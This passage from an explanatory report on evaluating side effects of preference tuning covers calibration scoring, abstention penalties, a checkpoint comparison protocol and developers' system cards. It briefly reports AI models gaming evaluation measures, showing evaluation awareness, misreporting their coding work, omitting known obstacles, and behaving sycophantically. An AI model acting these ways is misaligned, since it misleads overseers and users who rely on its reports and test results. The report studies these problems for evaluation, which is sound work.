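| Right, 99% confident | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Accuracy counts the two wrong answers equally, but the confident one adds about three times as much to the Brier score as the hesitant one, and nearly six times as much to the log score. In the earlier example, where the model's confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.996 while its accuracy stayed at 60 percent, the average Brier score would rise from 0.24 to 0.40 and the average log score from 0.67 to 2.18.

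Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best average score when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property. A model that is right 60 percent of the time can reach an ECE of zero by assigning 60 percent confidence to every answer, and its Brier score would be 0.24. Another model with the same accuracy might assign 90 percent confidence to half its answers and 30 percent to the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. Its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.15 because its confidence helps to identify the errors.

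The Brier score also improves when accuracy does, which can hide overconfidence. If the accuracy of the model with 0.996 confidence rose to 80 percent, its Brier score would fall to 0.20, better than the calibrated model's 0.24. Evaluators should therefore report ECE or a reliability diagram alongside the Brier score. With the log score, a few mistakes in the answer key can dominate the average, because an answer marked wrong at 99.99 percent confidence adds 9.2 to the total.

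ECE depends on how the evaluator groups answers into bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 71 percent confidence, of which 81 are right, and 100 at 79 percent, of which 69 are right. With ten equal bins, all 200 answers fall between 70 and 80 percent, average confidence and accuracy are both 75 percent, and ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and ECE is 0.10. Bins with few answers can also inflate ECE, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with ten answers per bin, all at 70 percent confidence, would have an ECE of about 0.11 on average. The ECEs of two checkpoints are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same bins and about the same number of answers for both.

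### The case for reporting calibration everywhere

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. For multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and programming tests, this would mostly mean adding a column to a table.

The paper makes an argument without new experiments, and it acknowledges that open-ended writing has no agreed definition of confidence or correctness. ECE scores for single-letter answers would be weak evidence of what users see, because a developer can improve the scores with a temperature adjustment that leaves the chat responses unchanged. Measuring calibration only on the final answer can also miss a confident mistake in the middle of a long chain of reasoning.

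It makes sense to report both calibration and AUROC, which measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The paper ranks AUROC as less useful, but that is debatable, because inflated confidence is easy to correct with a few hundred labelled questions, whereas no simple rescaling will help if a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

### Charging for wrong answers

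Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose changing how existing benchmarks score answers instead of adding another column of results. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing invented facts.

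Under their proposal, each question states a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when c is greater than the threshold t, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A threshold of 0 is ordinary accuracy scoring.

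Published results show how much the penalty matters. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an August and an October version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The August version had 46 percent accuracy and a 49 percent hallucination rate, and the October version had 44 percent and 52 percent. If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, the two versions score −0.03 and −0.08 points per question at a threshold of 0.5, and −1.01 and −1.12 at 0.75. A model that always answered "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both, although it would come last on accuracy. The comparison is unfair to GPT-5 because its instructions did not mention a penalty.

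Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the confidence threshold. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that often abstains does better under a harsh penalty and one that rarely abstains does better under a lenient one, so the ranking depends on a choice that the models aren't told about. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold. Evaluators can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises, without access to the model's probabilities.

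A model may fail this test because it misjudges its chance of being right or because it ignores the instruction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the second problem in training, where an earlier method that put the threshold in the prompt failed to teach models to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a new method meant to fix this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and the many other ways to express doubt.

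### A before-and-after protocol

Rescoring detects overconfidence but not the other side effects. A fuller test would give the same prompts to consecutive checkpoints from one model family, such as the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of Olmo 3 or Tülu 3. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show what changed during preference tuning.

The evaluator should choose the prompts before seeing any results, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with their 12 metaphor topics.

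Each checkpoint should be tested in both plain text and the chat format, with the same worked examples. If the difference between checkpoints appears only in the chat format, the format is part of the cause. Base models usually haven't been trained on the chat markers, so their results in that format are hard to interpret. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints gives clearer results.

The evaluator needs to sample every checkpoint at two temperature settings. Sampling at 1.0 shows how training changed the model's own probabilities, while sampling at each checkpoint's recommended setting shows what users would get. The evaluator can also fit a temperature to each checkpoint on half of the prompts, then compare the checkpoints at those temperatures on the other half. Any difference that remains is not due to a simple sharpening of the probabilities.

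Sampling several responses to each prompt separates the variation among a model's responses to one prompt from the differences between prompts. Sixteen samples per prompt are enough for many diversity measures, though pass@k at high k needs hundreds.

Each measure also needs a baseline, which is its value when the effect being tested for is absent. For similarity between responses, pairs of responses that express different ideas can provide it. For sycophancy, the evaluator can ask the model to check its answer without expressing a view. If the model changes 8 percent of its correct answers after this neutral request and 20 percent after the user objects, 12 percentage points are due to the objection. The developer has to repeat the preference tuning with a different random seed to find out how much two training runs differ by chance.

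A human baseline shows whether the model's responses are more uniform, or further from public opinion, than people's. The people writing the baseline responses should get the same prompts and a similar length limit, and they should work where they can't use a chatbot.

Finally, every comparison needs a confidence interval, including those that show no change in accuracy. If 5 percent of answers to 1,000 questions go from right to wrong and another 5 percent go from wrong to right, the measured change is zero, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. For open-ended prompts, the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts, because 50 responses to each of 100 prompts still cover only 100 prompts.

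None of this helps if the training itself went wrong. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that made the updates wrong while the loss and the reward looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

The computing cost is modest. With 500 prompts, four checkpoints, two formats, two temperatures and 16 samples, the protocol produces 128,000 responses, or about 38 million tokens at 300 tokens each. At $40 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the whole test would cost about $1,500. Smaller open models would cost much less.

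### What to measure

The table lists a measure for each side effect. Costs are relative to running an accuracy benchmark once.

| Side effect | Quantity to measure | Data needed | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Brier score, ECE and AUROC | Answer key and a confidence for each answer | Almost none if probabilities are stored | ECE depends on the bins, and the Brier score improves with accuracy |
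| Stable false answers | Share of wrong answers that recur in every sample | Factual questions, about 10 samples each | About 10 times | Errors in grouping answers by meaning |
| Less varied responses | Distinct ideas among usable responses, with embedding distance as a check | Open-ended prompts, 16 to 50 samples each, human responses | 16 to 50 times, plus labelling | Embeddings also respond to topic and style |
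| Correct answers no longer found | Pass@k at several values of k | Problems a program can check | Up to hundreds of times | Lucky guesses, and a best temperature that depends on k |
| Narrower opinions | Distance from survey results, and views covered in long answers | A survey of the relevant population and a list of reasonable views | Low for surveys, higher for long answers | An even split can score well, and forced choices exclude answers that combine views |
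| Weaker steerability | Share of questions on which the model takes either side when asked | Pairs of opposing perspectives | 2 to 3 times | Multiple choice can exaggerate the loss |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers dropped after an objection, minus those dropped after a neutral request | Questions with known answers | About 3 times | A stubborn model scores well, so some objections should be right |
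| Errors that people miss | Share of wrong answers people accept | Wrong answers from both checkpoints, and evaluators with a time limit | Hundreds of human judgments | Results depend on the evaluators' skill and time |
| Persuasiveness | Difference in opinion change | A randomised trial | Hundreds or thousands of people | Paid participants may not behave like ordinary users |

Testing with only one or two of these measures will miss changes that the others would detect. Bajaj cites a study of deployed AI agents in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure.

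Checking whether repeated samples agree is an easy test for false answers, but it misses those the model gives consistently. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each reading-comprehension question ten times. For about 12 percent of its wrong answers, all ten responses were identical, so a detector based on disagreement would have treated them as reliable. Detecting these errors requires an answer key or an outside source.

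### How many people a trial needs

To compare the average opinion change in two equal groups, the usual approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. The 1.96 allows a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

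| Effect (d) | People per group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 34,800 |

The American trial of persuasive texts had about 175 people in each group. Confirming its estimate of 0.03 for the preference stage would take about a hundred times as many.

If each person takes 15 minutes and earns $12 an hour, paying participants costs about $1,000 to detect an effect of 0.3 and $9,400 to detect one of 0.1. That is a small expense for a large developer, but a large one if the test is run on every checkpoint. The trial proposed for ordinary preference tuning has four groups, which doubles the number of people, and a follow-up a month later needs extra recruits to make up for those who drop out. Adjusting for starting opinions reduces the number needed, by about half if opinions before and after the conversation have a correlation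 of 0.7.

Trials of whether people notice errors have a yes-or-no outcome. Detecting a rise from 41 to 51 percent in the share of wrong answers people accept takes about 390 judgments per checkpoint if the judgments are independent. They usually aren't, because each evaluator judges many answers, so more are needed.

### Closed models and model judges

Outsiders can't run this protocol on most commercial assistants, because developers rarely publish the base or SFT checkpoints and often hide token probabilities. Outsiders can still compare successive releases, sample repeatedly and prompt the model to state its confidence, but they can't tell which training stage caused a change. The developers have the checkpoints and could run the protocol.

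*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a ready-made prompt for measuring stated confidence. The model sees a question and its earlier answer, then chooses one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of 10 percentage points. The wording could inflate the stated confidence because it presents the answer as the model's own, and models tend to overrate answers presented that way. An evaluator could run a second version that attributes the answer to someone else.

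Many measures of open-ended responses use a language model as the judge. If preference tuning has made the judge favor long, confident answers, it may score a side effect as an improvement. Kalai and colleagues note that even in mathematics, model graders sometimes mark wrong bluffs as correct. Part of this bias is easy to measure and remove. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because longer responses have more chances to meet the marking criteria. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6; afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol led by 57.0 to 56.5.

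A judge's bias towards a confident tone or conventional ideas is harder to correct. Evaluators can have people label a sample of the responses without telling them which checkpoint produced each one, then check whether the judge's errors favour the tuned model. Using several judges helps less if developers tuned them all on similar preferences.

### Training against the new measures

Any of these measures could stop working once developers train models to do well on it. A model can lower its ECE by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence every time, raise its diversity score by adding irrelevant details, or pass a sycophancy test by never changing its answer. Proper scoring rules prevent the first. For the others, evaluators need to pair measures so that gaming one worsens the result on the other, such as variety with quality, or resistance to wrong objections with acceptance of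 right ones. They should also keep some prompts secret.

Training on a measure can still be useful. Li, Dai and Li tuned models to phrase the same answer in more varied ways, which made their false answers less consistent and therefore easier to detect. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, detection AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84 after SFT and DPO on data with varied phrasing. Ordinary SFT alone raised it to 0.80, so the varied phrasing accounts for less than half of the gain.

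Models may also detect that they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog review of OpenAI's system card for those models, reports the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves well because it detects a sycophancy test may behave differently with users. Using prompts from real conversations, with personal details removed, makes tests harder to detect.

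### What developers report

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards, model cards or technical reports. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in nine of these documents, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report had included them. The two researchers describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

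The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, compares models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. This test measures accuracy on hard cases, but it doesn't show whether Astra was less confident when it was wrong. The card also reports how often the models misreport their own work. In coding tasks chosen to provoke misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol did it about four times as often as Astra.

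In the card's nine sections before its preparedness assessment, no heading mentions calibration, output diversity, sycophancy or persuasion. Related tests can appear under other headings, as the emotional reliance test does under health. In 2025, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among GPT-5's advances. According to Mowshowitz's review, the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Such omissions can make work look better to a rater, but the comparison doesn't show which part of training caused the change.

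Anthropic reports more on sycophancy, and its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Claude Fable 5.1 both describe investigations of it. The November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on malicious influence campaigns, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such campaigns are deliberate misuse, so tests for them don't measure how far an ordinary conversation shifts a user's opinions.

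### Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks before release. The beta version listed four: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced a revision that dropped persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", which cover only severe harms of a specific kind. OpenAI added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions.

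Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the revision no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). These tests matter because further tuning can change a model's behaviour while its benchmark scores stay the same.

OpenAI has since covered persuasion again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The framework defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". The company expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. The preparedness assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity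 and self-improvement capabilities.

Monitoring is a reasonable way to find organised campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts. It is a poor way to detect a shift of two or three points in ordinary users' opinions, because it has no control group and nobody asks users what they thought before the conversation.
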